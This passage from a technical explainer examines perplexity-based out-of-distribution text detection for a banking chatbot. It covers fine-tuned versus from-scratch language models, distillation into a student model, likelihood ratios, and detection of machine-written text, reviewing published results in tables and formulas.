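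For text, whether the criterion or the model causes the error depends on how the developer defines the ID source. If the source is everything customers type into the bank's chat window, it includes the occasional question about ibuprofen, and the criterion is at fault when such a question scores well. If the source is banking requests, the question has zero probability by definition, and the model is at fault. A practical language model gives every token some probability, so its scores for ID and OOD text always overlap to some degree. Both papers conclude that the developer has to specify what kind of OOD input to look for, and both discuss likelihood ratios as one way to do so.

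Overlap also means that a worse model can be a better detector, which matters when comparing the two training methods. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath treated a trained Glow model as the true source of ID images and trained a second Glow model on 40,000 of its samples. The second model predicted new samples worse than the first, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45. But it was better at separating them from photographs of celebrities, with an AUROC of 98% against 96%, because its errors raised the surprise it assigned to the photographs more than the surprise it assigned to the samples. A from-scratch language model could similarly predict banking requests worse than a fine-tuned one and still detect OOD texts better.

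### New styles and new classes

Arora and colleagues give the most detailed measurements of these errors in text. They fine-tuned the small GPT-2 for one epoch on the ID texts of each of 14 dataset pairs and used perplexity as the score. For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa as a classifier on the same texts and used its confidence in the label it ranked highest as the score.

Twelve pairs are mainly background shifts. Six of these combine SST-2 and IMDB film reviews with Yelp business reviews. The other six combine SNLI, MNLI and RTE, datasets in which a system decides whether the second of two statements follows from the first. The remaining two pairs are semantic shifts, in which some classes of a news or encyclopedia dataset are ID and the rest are OOD. The last column gives the difference in percentage points between the classifier's accuracy on OOD and ID texts.

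| ID text | OOD text | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, confidence | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9 | 66.2 | −1.8 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 96.9 | 82.6 | −6.3 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 77.9 | 67.1 | −0.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9 | 85.9 | −9.3 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 86.6 | 61.8 | −5.0 |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6 | 78.7 | −22.6 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 96.7 | 75.6 | −12.2 |
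| RTE | SNLI | 81.2 | 45.1 | +6.9 |
| RTE | MNLI | 81.4 | 55.5 | +2.2 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 75.7 | 56.1 | −4.4 |
| MNLI | RTE | 68.0 | 76.5 | −8.3 |
| News, 5 classes | News, other 36 classes | 60.2 | 78.9 | |
| DBPedia, 4 classes | DBPedia, other 10 classes | 75.4 | 88.8 | |

Perplexity beat confidence on 11 of the 12 background shifts, often by a wide margin, but detecting a shift isn't always useful. The SST-2 classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp reviews than on its own film reviews, so a detector that flags nearly all Yelp reviews withholds answers that would have been right. On SNLI against RTE, accuracy fell by 22.6 points, so a flag would have been useful. Perplexity gave high scores in both cases because it measures unfamiliar wording, not the risk of a wrong label.

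On new classes, perplexity did clearly worse than confidence. In the news test, all the stories came from HuffPost and differed mainly in subject. To catch 95% of the stories from other classes, the perplexity detector would have had to flag 88.5% of the ID stories. Word choice alone separates these classes poorly. A simple word-count classifier reached an AUROC of only 72%, even though it was trained on labelled ID and OOD stories.

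A simulation in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* suggests that a better language model would not fully solve this. Arora and colleagues replaced texts with sets of 200 random numbers so they could calculate the true probabilities. In the test of new semantic features, 40 of the numbers depended on the label and 160 did not. The exact probability of an input still generally detected semantic shifts less well than the exact classifier's confidence. Random variation in the 160 irrelevant numbers partly hid the change in the other 40, much as the ordinary words in a question about pensions hide the word "pension".

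The breadth of the ID text also matters. Arora and colleagues used each of five MNLI genres in turn as ID text. Perplexity detected articles from the magazine *Slate* with an AUROC of 82% when fiction was the ID text, but it detected fiction with an AUROC of only 61% when *Slate* was the ID text. This is probably because magazine articles on many subjects are hard to predict, so a detector trained on them only flags text with a higher perplexity. The image models had a similar asymmetry between varied photographs and simple house numbers.

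### Repetition and small changes

Arora and colleagues also used eight challenge sets that other researchers built to expose weaknesses in classifiers. One consists of IMDB reviews that people edited as little as possible to reverse the opinion. The other seven are for testing systems trained on MNLI, a dataset of premises paired with hypotheses that may or may not follow from them.

| Challenge set | What distinguishes it | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, confidence |
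| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HANS | Sentences from fixed templates | 98.3 | 55.0 |
| Edited IMDB | Minimal edits that reverse the opinion | 53.5 | 63.7 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added once | 44.5 | 60.5 |
| Spelling Error | One misspelled word | 43.9 | 57.7 |
| Word Overlap | "and true is true" added once | 42.4 | 61.7 |
| Numerical Reasoning | Pairs about quantities, with much shared wording | 27.5 | 75.8 |
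| Length Mismatch | "and true is true" added five times | 19.6 | 51.6 |
| Antonym | A word exchanged for its opposite | 4.5 | 55.3 |

Repetition produces the lowest scores. A language model that has just processed a phrase gives it a high probability of occurring again, so later copies lower the average number of bits per token. Suppose a faulty web form sends the earlier question about organ repair four times in one message. If the question has ten tokens, the first copy contributes 60 bits at 6 bits per token, and the other three might contribute only 0.5 bits per token, or 15 bits in all. The mean falls from 6 bits to 1.9 and the perplexity from 64 to 3.7, well below the 11.3 of a typical banking request.

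The Antonym pairs produce the same effect without looking odd. If the premise is "The branch opens early on Saturdays" and the hypothesis is "The branch opens late on Saturdays", the hypothesis repeats most of the premise. GPT-2 gave such pairs lower perplexity than ordinary MNLI pairs about 95% of the time. Shared wording doesn't always prevent detection, however. HANS pairs also overlap heavily, but perplexity detected nearly all of them, presumably because their artificial sentences raised perplexity more than the overlap lowered it.

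The error on repetitive text seems to come more from the model than from the criterion. People who write MNLI sentences would rarely add the same phrase five times, so a perfect model of MNLI would give such a text a tiny probability. GPT-2 gives it a high probability because copying earlier words is a good way to predict most text.

Small changes also cause errors, because their effect is averaged over all the tokens in a pair. If a misspelling adds 10 bits to a pair of 40 tokens, the mean rises by only 0.25 bits, and ordinary pairs differ from each other by more than that. This explains why the AUROC for Negation, Spelling Error and Word Overlap is close to 50%, but not why it is 6 to 8 points below 50%. A misspelling should raise perplexity if it has any effect, so the altered pairs may also differ from the ordinary ones in some way that Arora and colleagues don't discuss.

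The edited film reviews may not be OOD. A review edited to call a film dull instead of gripping is still an ordinary film review, so a detector that accepts it is arguably correct. The word-counting classifier with access to OOD examples reached only 77.5% on these reviews, compared with at least 97% on each of the other challenge sets.

### Which errors a from-scratch model should share

Arora and colleagues tested only fine-tuned language models, the largest of which had 345 million parameters. The evidence for from-scratch models varies from error to error.

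Wu and colleagues measured how much difficulty both models have with new classes. On the science newsgroup posts, for example, training from scratch reduced the error, but most of it remained.

A from-scratch model's score is also an average over the tokens in a text, so a small change tends to have little effect on it. A misspelling may stand out more under a from-scratch model, but so would the typing errors of genuine customers, and the bank might gain little from using one.

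It is harder to predict whether both models make the same errors on repeated text. A transformer has to learn to copy, and it can do so only from texts in which words recur. MNLI has hundreds of thousands of pairs with shared wording, so a model trained on it from scratch would probably learn to copy and make the same errors as a fine-tuned one. A model trained on a few thousand short banking requests might not learn to copy. It would then assign the later copies of the organ question nearly as high a perplexity as the first, and the detector would still flag the message. Nobody appears to have tested this.

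### Machine-written text

Text from large language models also tends to have low perplexity. *Detecting the Machine*, the 2026 benchmark, compared length-matched human and machine answers to similar questions. HC3 contains ChatGPT's answers on subjects such as finance and medicine, and ELI5 contains Mistral-7B's answers to questions from a Reddit forum.

| Scoring model | Dataset | Median perplexity, human | Median perplexity, machine |
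| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | HC3 | 44.3 | 11.4 |
| GPT-2 Small | ELI5 | 40.4 | 18.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | HC3 | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | ELI5 | 25.1 | 10.0 |

Across five scoring models, the median perplexity of machine-generated text was between 0.24 and 0.45 times that of human text. GPT-2 XL has about 13 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small and predicts both kinds of text better, but the ratio hardly changes. A detector that treats high perplexity as a sign of unfamiliar text would rank the human text as more unfamiliar in roughly 90% of human–machine pairs.

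How programs generate text contributes to this. The benchmark's Mistral answers came from a sampler that made likely tokens even more likely and, at each step, kept only the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. Applied to a perfect model of the coin, these settings would discard tails at every toss and produce the all-heads text, so real samplers can behave like the faulty recorder.

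These results come from general models without fine-tuning on ID text. For a fine-tuned detector, they mean that machine-written text starts with a low base surprise. The HC3 medians differ by about 2 bits per token under GPT-2 Small, and in the earlier example a 1.4-bit advantage was enough for a recipe to pass as a banking request. A medical question that a customer drafted with a chatbot could therefore be harder to catch than one typed unaided, although fine-tuning might reduce the difference.

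A from-scratch model has no earlier pretraining that would lower its perplexity on machine prose. It may assign polished machine prose high perplexity if its ID text consists of terse requests full of typos, or very low perplexity if its ID text is also polished. The benchmark includes no from-scratch model that could be used to determine which effect is stronger.

Adding a lower threshold to the upper one, as in the typicality test, would catch machine-written text only where its perplexity is below that of nearly all genuine requests. The detector would also flag some of the most formulaic genuine requests, such as "What is my balance?", because their perplexity is very low too.

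## Training a new model to imitate the fine-tuned one

A fine-tuned model tends to give low surprise to fluent English of any kind, while a from-scratch model has too little text to predict every genuine banking request well. Wu and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by training a third model through distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs and internal states of a teacher model. For the bank, their method takes four steps:

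1. The developer fine-tunes GPT-2 on the banking requests. This model is the teacher.
2. The developer creates a student with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Both models process the same banking requests, and a training program adjusts the student's weights to bring its next-token probabilities and hidden vectors closer to the teacher's.
4. The developer discards the teacher, sets a threshold on held-out requests and scores new messages by their mean surprise under the student.

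### The two losses

Suppose a request in the training data reads "My card was declined at the shop". In ordinary training, the only target after "the" is "shop". The teacher supplies a probability for each of the 50,257 tokens, so the student also learns that "pharmacy" would have been a reasonable continuation. These probabilities add a lot of information when the sample is small.

The first loss compares the two sets of probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With T for the teacher, S for the student and v for each token in the vocabulary, it is

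$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_v p_T(v)\,\log_2\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

If the teacher gives "shop", "pharmacy" and "till" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the student gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the divergence is 0.5 + 0 − 0.25 = 0.25 bits. It is zero only when the two models agree completely. The prediction loss is the average over the N tokens of a text:

$$L_{\text{pred}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x_{<i}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)$$

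Wu and colleagues print this loss with a minus sign in front, in both an early and a later version of their paper, but the sign is almost certainly a misprint. The divergence is never negative and has no upper limit, so minimising the printed formula would push the student ever further from the teacher. Such a student would predict ID text very badly and could hardly have produced their results.

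The second loss compares hidden vectors, which each model computes for every token at each of its 12 layers. A simple method would pair the layers in advance, for instance the student's layer 5 with the teacher's layer 5. Wu and colleagues instead let the pairing vary from token to token. For token i at student layer l, the program measures the distance from the student's vector h to the teacher's vector t at every teacher layer j:

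$$d_{l,i}(j) = \left\| h_{l,i} - W_j\, t_{j,i} \right\|_2$$

Training also adjusts the matrix W_j, which can rotate and stretch the teacher's vectors before the comparison. The program then keeps only the K smallest distances, written d⁽¹⁾ to d⁽ᴷ⁾, and the loss for layer l is

$$L_l(x) = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k\, d^{(k)}_{l,i}$$

Wu and colleagues set K to 2. Suppose the student's layer-5 vector for "card" is closest to the teacher's vectors at layers 4 and 6, at distances of 3 and 4, and both weights β are 0.5. The token then adds (1.5 + 2) / 2 = 1.75 to the sum over tokens, and the next training step pulls the student's vector towards those two vectors, with no effect from the other ten layers. For "declined", the closest layers might be 6 and 7. Wu and colleagues reasoned that K = 1 would combine nothing across teacher layers and that a larger K might add noise.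 Training also adjusts the weights β. With the formula as printed, shrinking them alone would lower the loss, so the code presumably constrains them.

The full loss adds the two parts over all ID training texts:

$$L = \sum_x \Big[\lambda\, L_{\text{pred}}(x) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=3}^{9} L_l(x)\Big]$$

Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.5. This doesn't give the two parts equal influence, because a divergence between probabilities and a sum of distances over seven layers are on different scales.

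The full loss has no term for the word the customer typed next. A student that matched the teacher on every possible text would therefore have the same perplexities and make the same errors, including failing to flag the recipe as OOD. The method can beat the teacher only if the student imitates the teacher well on ID text and less well on OOD text.

### Gains over the from-scratch model

The changes in this table are in percentage points, relative to the from-scratch model without a teacher.

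| Test | AUROC, student | Change | FAR95, student | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLINC150 | 92.51 ± 0.18 | +0.78 | 27.16 ± 0.65 | −1.15 |
| SST | 97.97 ± 0.40 | +1.37 | 9.50 ± 2.09 | −8.48 |
| ROSTD | 99.14 ± 0.03 | +0.04 | 3.79 ± 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Newsgroups: computing | 92.41 ± 0.22 | +1.12 | 43.30 ± 1.55 | −6.06 |
| Newsgroups: recreation | 87.68 ± 0.15 | +2.32 | 54.66 ± 1.41 | −9.62 |
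| Newsgroups: science | 69.83 ± 0.29 | +2.03 | 84.95 ± 0.54 | −0.17 |
| Newsgroups: miscellaneous | 89.02 ± 0.24 | +4.01 | 44.66 ± 0.73 | −18.90 |
| Newsgroups: politics | 88.47 ± 0.15 | +0.94 | 50.85 ± 1.07 | −0.47 |
| Newsgroups: religion | 87.51 ± 0.11 | +1.03 | 55.74 ± 0.92 | −2.83 |
| AG News: business | 92.38 ± 0.11 | +0.89 | 29.94 ± 0.68 | −2.62 |
| AG News: science | 85.12 ± 0.19 | +1.36 | 51.18 ± 0.38 | −3.24 |
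| AG News: sports | 97.31 ± 0.06 | +0.31 | 9.27 ± 0.36 | −1.48 |
| AG News: world | 89.89 ± 0.04 | +0.43 | 37.86 ± 0.35 | −0.65 |

The gain in AUROC exceeds the sum of the two models' standard deviations in every test except ROSTD, where the from-scratch model already scored 99.10%. The fall in FAR95 exceeds that sum in only eight of the 13 tests. The exceptions are ROSTD, world news, and the computing, science and politics newsgroup classes. On SST, FAR95 falls from 17.98% to 9.50%, which exceeds the sum despite the large variation between runs.

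The student's median AUROC gain is only 1.0 point, compared with the 4.7 points that from-scratch training gained over fine-tuning. On CLINC150, the student wrongly flags about 50 fewer of the 4,500 in-distribution queries. A bank that already uses a from-scratch model would notice little difference unless its sample was very small.

The largest gain is on the miscellaneous newsgroup class, which has 577 training posts. On this class, the student also raises fewer false alarms than either the from-scratch or the fine-tuned model. Gains average 1.9 points across the newsgroup classes but 0.7 on AG News, which has 30,000 training articles per class. This pattern fits the argument Wu and colleagues made in the early version of their paper that a from-scratch model may fit a small, varied sample poorly and give new ID texts high perplexity, and that a teacher can help it generalise. In the later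 version, they put more weight on compact representations, an explanation with weaker evidence.

The student also has a higher average AUROC than DATE on both topic datasets, but MDF+IMLM beats the student in three of the four AG News classes.

### Removing parts of the method

Wu and colleagues tested two variants of the student, both on SST. The table sets them beside the full method and the two baselines.

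| Model | AUROC | FAR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student, full method | 97.97 ± 0.40 | 9.50 ± 2.09 |
| Student without the hidden-vector loss | 97.07 ± 0.23 | 14.53 ± 1.05 |
| From-scratch model without a teacher | 96.60 ± 0.65 | 17.98 ± 3.47 |
| Student starting from GPT-2's weights | 94.12 ± 0.60 | 31.72 ± 3.20 |
| Fine-tuned teacher | 92.67 ± 0.19 | 33.67 ± 1.21 |

Matching the hidden vectors helps by more than the variation between runs. The evidence for the prediction loss on its own is weaker, because it raises AUROC by 0.47 points over the from-scratch model, which is less than that model's standard deviation. Wu and colleagues say the teacher's probabilities give the student more information than the actual next words do, which is plausible, but this test doesn't establish it.

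Starting the student from GPT-2's weights hurts detection far more than dropping the hidden-vector loss does. The student then repeats most of the teacher's false alarms, even though its training texts and teacher are unchanged. On this dataset, pre-training therefore does its harm mainly through the starting weights, and much less through the teacher's outputs on ID text.

A third variant, in which the student's teacher was itself trained from scratch, would have been useful. Learning from a teacher's full set of probabilities can improve a student even when the teacher has no extra information, because it discourages overconfident predictions. If a from-scratch teacher produced the same gain, pre-training would not be the cause.

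In two-dimensional plots by Wu and colleagues, the student separates ID and OOD texts most clearly. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the teacher learned to separate meanings during pre-training and that this ability transferred to the student, but the plots can't show where the ability came from.

### What can pass from teacher to student

Wu and colleagues claim that the student avoids leakage because it trains only on ID texts. Its inputs contain no OOD text, but the teacher's outputs depend on weights shaped by pre-training. The claim therefore holds only if those outputs pass on nothing harmful from pre-training.

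Suppose GPT-2's training corpus contained many copies of one pancake recipe, and the teacher can still complete it from its opening words. No banking request contains those words, so the teacher never produces the recipe during distillation, and the new model has no direct way to learn a long memorised passage like this one. At most, a request might share a short phrase with the recipe, such as "leave it for ten minutes", and the teacher might then favour the recipe's next word.

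General fluency can pass from the teacher to the student much more easily. GPT-2 uses the same vector for a word as an input and as a possible output. If the teacher gives "pharmacy" and "shop" similar probabilities after many banking phrases, the student will probably learn similar vectors for them, even if no request contains "pharmacy". When a customer later types "pharmacy", the student can use what it learned about "shop" to predict the next words. That helps with genuine requests containing new words, but it may slightly lower the surprise of the ibuprofen question.

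There is also an indirect route, because a student that matches the teacher's probabilities on enough inputs may end up computing nearly the same function everywhere. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, demonstrated this with a small transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. They trained a teacher on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums and stopped before it had fully learned the rule, so it had memorised its answers. They then trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for some of the memorised sums. When that share was large enough, the student also answered all the other memorised sums correctly. On sums outside the teacher's training set, it did only about as well as the teacher.

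The effect depended on temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. High temperatures flatten the probabilities and make differences between unlikely answers more visible. The student learned the memorised answers at a temperature of 10, while at 0.1 its performance no longer depended on the teacher. Wu and colleagues' formula has no temperature, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1. Behrens and Zdeborová also report that a student recovered held-out items at better than chance from a GPT-2 teacher fine-tuned on random pairings of token sequences and classes.

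These experiments refute the general argument that a student can't learn what it was never trained on. They are less worrying for the bank, because the recovered sums were of the same kind as the student's training sums, while a pancake recipe is very different from a banking request.

An image classifier can inherit its teacher's behaviour on altered images that were not used in distillation. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, trained a teacher to ignore colour changes and distilled it using images without those changes. The student gave the same answer to an original and a recoloured image 82.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a student trained without a teacher. The figure dropped considerably when the teacher lacked the colour training, so the student had inherited something specific to its teacher. Matching a middle layer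 alone had little effect, and matching deeper layers transferred more. By analogy, the prediction loss may be more likely to transfer unwanted knowledge than the hidden-vector loss on layers 3 to 9, though nobody has established this for language models.

In Wu and colleagues' results, the student's AUROC is 5.3 points higher than the teacher's on SST and about 13 points higher on the recreation and politics newsgroups, so the student isn't a copy of the teacher. It could still have learned a few passages that the teacher memorised, because that would barely change its AUROC.

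The developer could test for leakage by adding an invented passage to the teacher's training data, repeating it until the teacher can reproduce it, and then fine-tuning the teacher and distilling it into a student on banking requests alone. The developer would distill a second student from a teacher that never trained on the passage. If the passage had lower surprise under the first student than under the second over several runs, information about it would have leaked through the teacher's outputs.

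The choice of texts for distillation also matters. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) found that adding external data let students acquire knowledge of domains absent from their own training data, though this knowledge was often fragile. A bank with only a few thousand requests might add general web text, since the teacher can supply probabilities for any text. But the student would then also learn to predict unrelated text, such as recipes, which could make its perplexity a worse out-of-distribution score.

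### The ChatGPT experiment

Wu and colleagues also used the student to detect machine-written text on HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers. They reversed the usual roles, treating ChatGPT's answers as ID and human answers as OOD, because ChatGPT's answers tend to have low perplexity. They trained on 13,442 ChatGPT texts and tested on 13,443 other ChatGPT texts and 58,546 human texts.

The student reached an AUROC of 99.80% and a FAR95 of 0.61%, compared with AUROCs of 75.80% for DATE and 91.53% for the best version of MDF+IMLM. A RoBERTa classifier trained on labelled examples of both human and ChatGPT text did slightly better than the student, with an AUROC of 99.98%. When given a human and a ChatGPT answer to the same question, the student identified the ChatGPT answer 100.00% of the time. Human evaluators in the original HC3 study were right 90% of the time overall and 79% of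 the time on finance questions, but they judged only a subset of the pairs.

The experiment provides little evidence about distillation, because Wu and colleagues give no HC3 results for the fine-tuned or from-scratch model. Either might have done almost as well, since even the general models in *Detecting the Machine* ranked most human–machine pairs correctly by perplexity.

The result is also specific to the ChatGPT of early 2023. A student trained on that system's answers learns its patterns, and text from a newer model with different patterns could have high perplexity under the student. The detector would then classify that text as human.

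## Comparing the probabilities of two models

A developer can keep the fine-tuned model, rather than replace it through distillation, and change the score to a likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities that this model and a second model assign to the same text. The likelihood ratio is older than neural language models and comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about the best possible statistical test.

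### The best test when both sources are known

Suppose the bank knew how often each message occurs among banking requests and how often it occurs among the texts that the detector should flag. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that the best detector then flags the messages with the highest ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}$$

No other rule with the same false-alarm rate catches more OOD texts. The reasoning is like spending a budget. Flagging a message costs its share of the ID texts in false alarms and gains its share of the OOD texts in catches, so the detector should start with the messages that gain the most per false alarm. Here are three invented messages:

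| Message | Share of ID texts | Share of OOD texts | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "When are you open?" | 4% | 40% | 10 |
| "I hereby give notice of closure" | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| "Send 900 forints to Pécs" | 2% | 0.2% | 0.1 |

If the bank accepts false alarms on 4% of its requests, flagging the least probable messages selects the last two and catches 2.2% of the OOD texts, while using the ratio selects the first and catches 40%.

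The bank can train a model of its own requests, but it has no model of everything else. Perplexity amounts to a particular guess about that missing model. Suppose that an OOD text consists of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of V tokens, all equally likely. A text of N tokens then has probability 1/Vᴺ, and the logarithm of the ratio, divided by the number of tokens, is

$$\frac{1}{N}\log_2\frac{V^{-N}}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)} = s(x) - \log_2 V$$

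where s is the mean surprise under the ID model. The last term is the same for every text (15.6 bits with GPT-2's vocabulary), so this score ranks texts exactly as perplexity does. Among texts of equal length, perplexity is therefore the ideal score for catching random tokens. It is not ideal for catching recipes. As Zhang and colleagues point out, meaningful language makes up a tiny part of all possible strings, so a developer who expects OOD texts to be meaningful already knows a lot about them.

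Total probability, without the division by length, corresponds to the even odder guess that all possible texts up to some maximum length are equally likely. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible texts by V, so nearly all of them would have the maximum length. A long text would then look out-of-distribution because of its length alone.

A second language model is a better guess than random tokens. The per-token score is then the text's mean surprise under the ID model minus its mean surprise under the second model. The detector flags texts for which this difference is high.

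### Selecting parliamentary language from the news

Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, used this difference to find ID text instead of rejecting OOD text. They wanted to model European Parliament text and had a news collection of about 3.4 billion tokens, most of it irrelevant. They trained one n-gram model on parliamentary proceedings and another on a random sample of the news. They then scored every news sentence by the parliamentary model's mean surprise minus the news model's, and kept the sentences with the lowest scores.

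A model trained on all the news predicted new parliamentary text with a perplexity of 135. Training only on sentences selected by their perplexity under the parliamentary model lowered this to 124 at best, using 36% of the news. Selecting by the difference lowered it to 101, using less than 7%. This is indirect evidence for detection, because Moore and Lewis measured how useful the selected text was, not how many sentences they classified correctly. But the task is similar to the bank's, and the second model clearly helped.

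The second model's training text may include some ID text, as the news presumably included some sentences that could have come from a parliamentary debate. If π is the share of such text, an ideal second model gives

$$\frac{p_{\text{second}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)} = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}$$

The right-hand side rises with the ideal ratio whenever π is below 1, so the ranking of texts doesn't change. A bank can therefore use a second model whose training corpus contained banking conversations, as long as they were a small part of it. As π approaches 1, however, all scores approach the same value and small modelling errors determine the ranking. In the extreme case, both corpora come from the same distribution and every sentence scores zero, which the abstract of *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017), reproduced in Ohio State University's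 *Clippers 10/13*, describes as a structural problem of the method.

Moore and Lewis also measured the effect of length. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the correlation with sentence length was −0.92 for the total log-probability difference but only 0.04 for the per-word difference. Most news sentences fit the news model better, so each additional word tended to lower the total, and selecting by the total would have favoured very short sentences. In a further experiment, selecting by the total was not significantly better than selecting at random.

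The two models were deliberately given similar amounts of training text and the same vocabulary. Otherwise, part of the difference in their probabilities would have come from one model being better at English in general.

### Models of the background

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Ren, Liu and colleagues introduced the ratio to neural OOD detection, using images and genomic sequences. They argued that an input's likelihood can depend mostly on background statistics, which carry little information about its class. They therefore divided this likelihood by the input's likelihood under a background model trained on randomly altered ID data. The alterations destroy much of what is specific to the data but leave the background statistics largely intact.

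The earlier division of a text into semantic features s and background features b explains the intended effect. If the ID model M and the background model B predict the background equally well, it cancels:

$$\frac{p_M(x)}{p_B(x)} = \frac{p_M(s)\,p_M(b)}{p_B(s)\,p_B(b)} \approx \frac{p_M(s)}{p_B(s)}$$

The ID model is in the numerator, so a low ratio suggests that the text is OOD. At the bank, the score would depend less on the solicitor's prose and more on the word "pension". This helps if the bank wants to detect only new kinds of request, but not if it also wants to detect unfamiliar styles.

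Gangal and colleagues applied the idea to requests in dialogue systems. They trained two recurrent networks from scratch, one on the original ID requests and one on corrupted copies in which each word had a 50% chance of being replaced by a random word. "Wake me up at seven tomorrow" might become "wake rain up at alarm the". The second network can still learn which words are common but learns much less about which words belong together. Gangal and colleagues drew the replacement words with equal probability, in proportion to word frequency, or in proportion to the square root of word frequency. The table gives AUROC in percent.

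| Score | ROSTD | SNIPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood alone | 95.4 | 81.7 |
| Ratio, equal probability | 94.7 | 90.0 |
| Ratio, frequency | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| Ratio, square root of frequency | 96.4 | 92.7 |

SNIPS contains requests with seven intents, some of which Gangal and colleagues held out as OOD. The ratio did better than likelihood alone on SNIPS with every kind of corruption. On ROSTD, two of the three versions did worse than likelihood alone, and all three had a higher FAR95 (between 20% and 42%, against 19%). Gangal and colleagues nevertheless write that the ratio always outperforms likelihood. The best corruption also differed between the datasets, so a bank with no OOD examples would have difficulty choosing one.

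They got better results from a language model that also receives the intent label. The model computes the probability of the request given each intent, and the detector adds up these probabilities, weighted by how common each intent is. On ROSTD, this raised the AUROC to 97.4% without a background model and 98.2% with one. Unlike perplexity from an ordinary language model, this score requires requests labelled by intent.

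### The base model as the second model

A developer who has fine-tuned a model already has a second one, the base model. Jin and colleagues tried this pair with GPT-2 in 2022, as a baseline for a method of their own based on contrastive learning, and their method did better. Zhang and colleagues revived the ratio with larger models in a paper at the 2025 AISTATS conference. Their score is

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

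and the detector flags a text when S is high. Their argument is that a base model has trained on so much text that it approximates human language as a whole, which is a reasonable stand-in for unknown OOD text.

Per token, the logarithm of this score is minus the gain from fine-tuning, so the base surprise that misled the fine-tuned detector cancels. For the invented example from earlier, the scores are:

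| Text (illustrative values) | Fine-tuned surprise | Gain | Ratio per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking request (ID) | 3.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 0.35 |
| Plain web prose (OOD) | 3.4 bits | 0.2 bits | 0.87 |
| Obscure topic (OOD) | 6.0 bits | 0.0 bits | 1.00 |

A threshold of 0.6 (a gain of about 0.7 bits) separates the request from both OOD texts. The bank can set such a threshold from held-out requests, as it would for perplexity.

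The ratio also removes most of the harm from leakage of OOD texts. If the base model has memorised a recipe and fine-tuning preserves that memory, the recipe's surprise is close to zero under both models, and so is the gain. If fine-tuning weakens the memory, the gain is negative and the recipe is even easier to flag. Leakage of ID texts is now the greater danger. If the base model has memorised the bank's published sample dialogues, fine-tuning can hardly lower their surprise, so requests that repeat them have a small gain and look unfamiliar.

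Scoring takes about twice as much computation because both models must process each text. With LoRA, the bank doesn't need to store a second set of weights, since switching off the small correction restores the base model.

### Results with Llama 2

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on ID text and compared the ratio with a score they call likelihood. In the spam tests, the ID text consisted of legitimate messages. For SNIPS, they held out requests about the weather and restaurant bookings. The table gives AUROC in percent for the 7-billion-parameter model.

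| Test | Likelihood | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROSTD | 96.0 | 99.4 |
| SNIPS | 91.2 | 99.3 |
| CLINC150 | 82.1 | 91.7 |
| Enron email, spam | 72.1 | 99.1 |
| Ling-Spam email, spam | 55.2 | 96.7 |
| SpamAssassin email, spam | 96.4 | 96.0 |
| SMS, spam | 96.0 | 86.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups against SST-2 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups against IMDB | 75.5 | 100.0 |

The ratio has a higher AUROC than likelihood in seven of these nine tests, often by a lot. But the likelihood column reports total likelihood rather than fine-tuned perplexity, so the gains don't measure how much a bank would benefit from replacing perplexity with the ratio. Because the likelihood is a total, the length effect described earlier is enough to explain its AUROC of 0.8% against SST-2.

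It is also unclear which model supplies the likelihood. Zhang and colleagues write it as p_θ(x), where p_θ is the base model in their definition of the ratio but a model of the ID text in their account of earlier work. Taken literally, the notation means that the baseline uses the base model, which has never trained on the ID text. An AUROC of 96.0% on ROSTD would then be surprisingly high, though requests about alarms and the weather may be easier to predict than the annotators' varied sentences. If the baseline uses the base model, comparing it with the ratio shows the combined effect of fine-tuning and taking a ratio.

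Zhang and colleagues also claim that the ratio overtakes Jin and colleagues' contrastive method as models get larger. On CLINC150 the ratio scores 91.7%, against 90.2% for the contrastive method, which Zhang and colleagues ran themselves. But they report no ratio results for GPT-2 on the same data, and going from 7 to 13 billion parameters barely changes the results on the dialogue datasets. On SMS spam the larger model does worse, at 81.0%. These results support the claim that the ratio can work well with a 7-billion-parameter model, but not that a larger model improves it.

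### Adding up the gain

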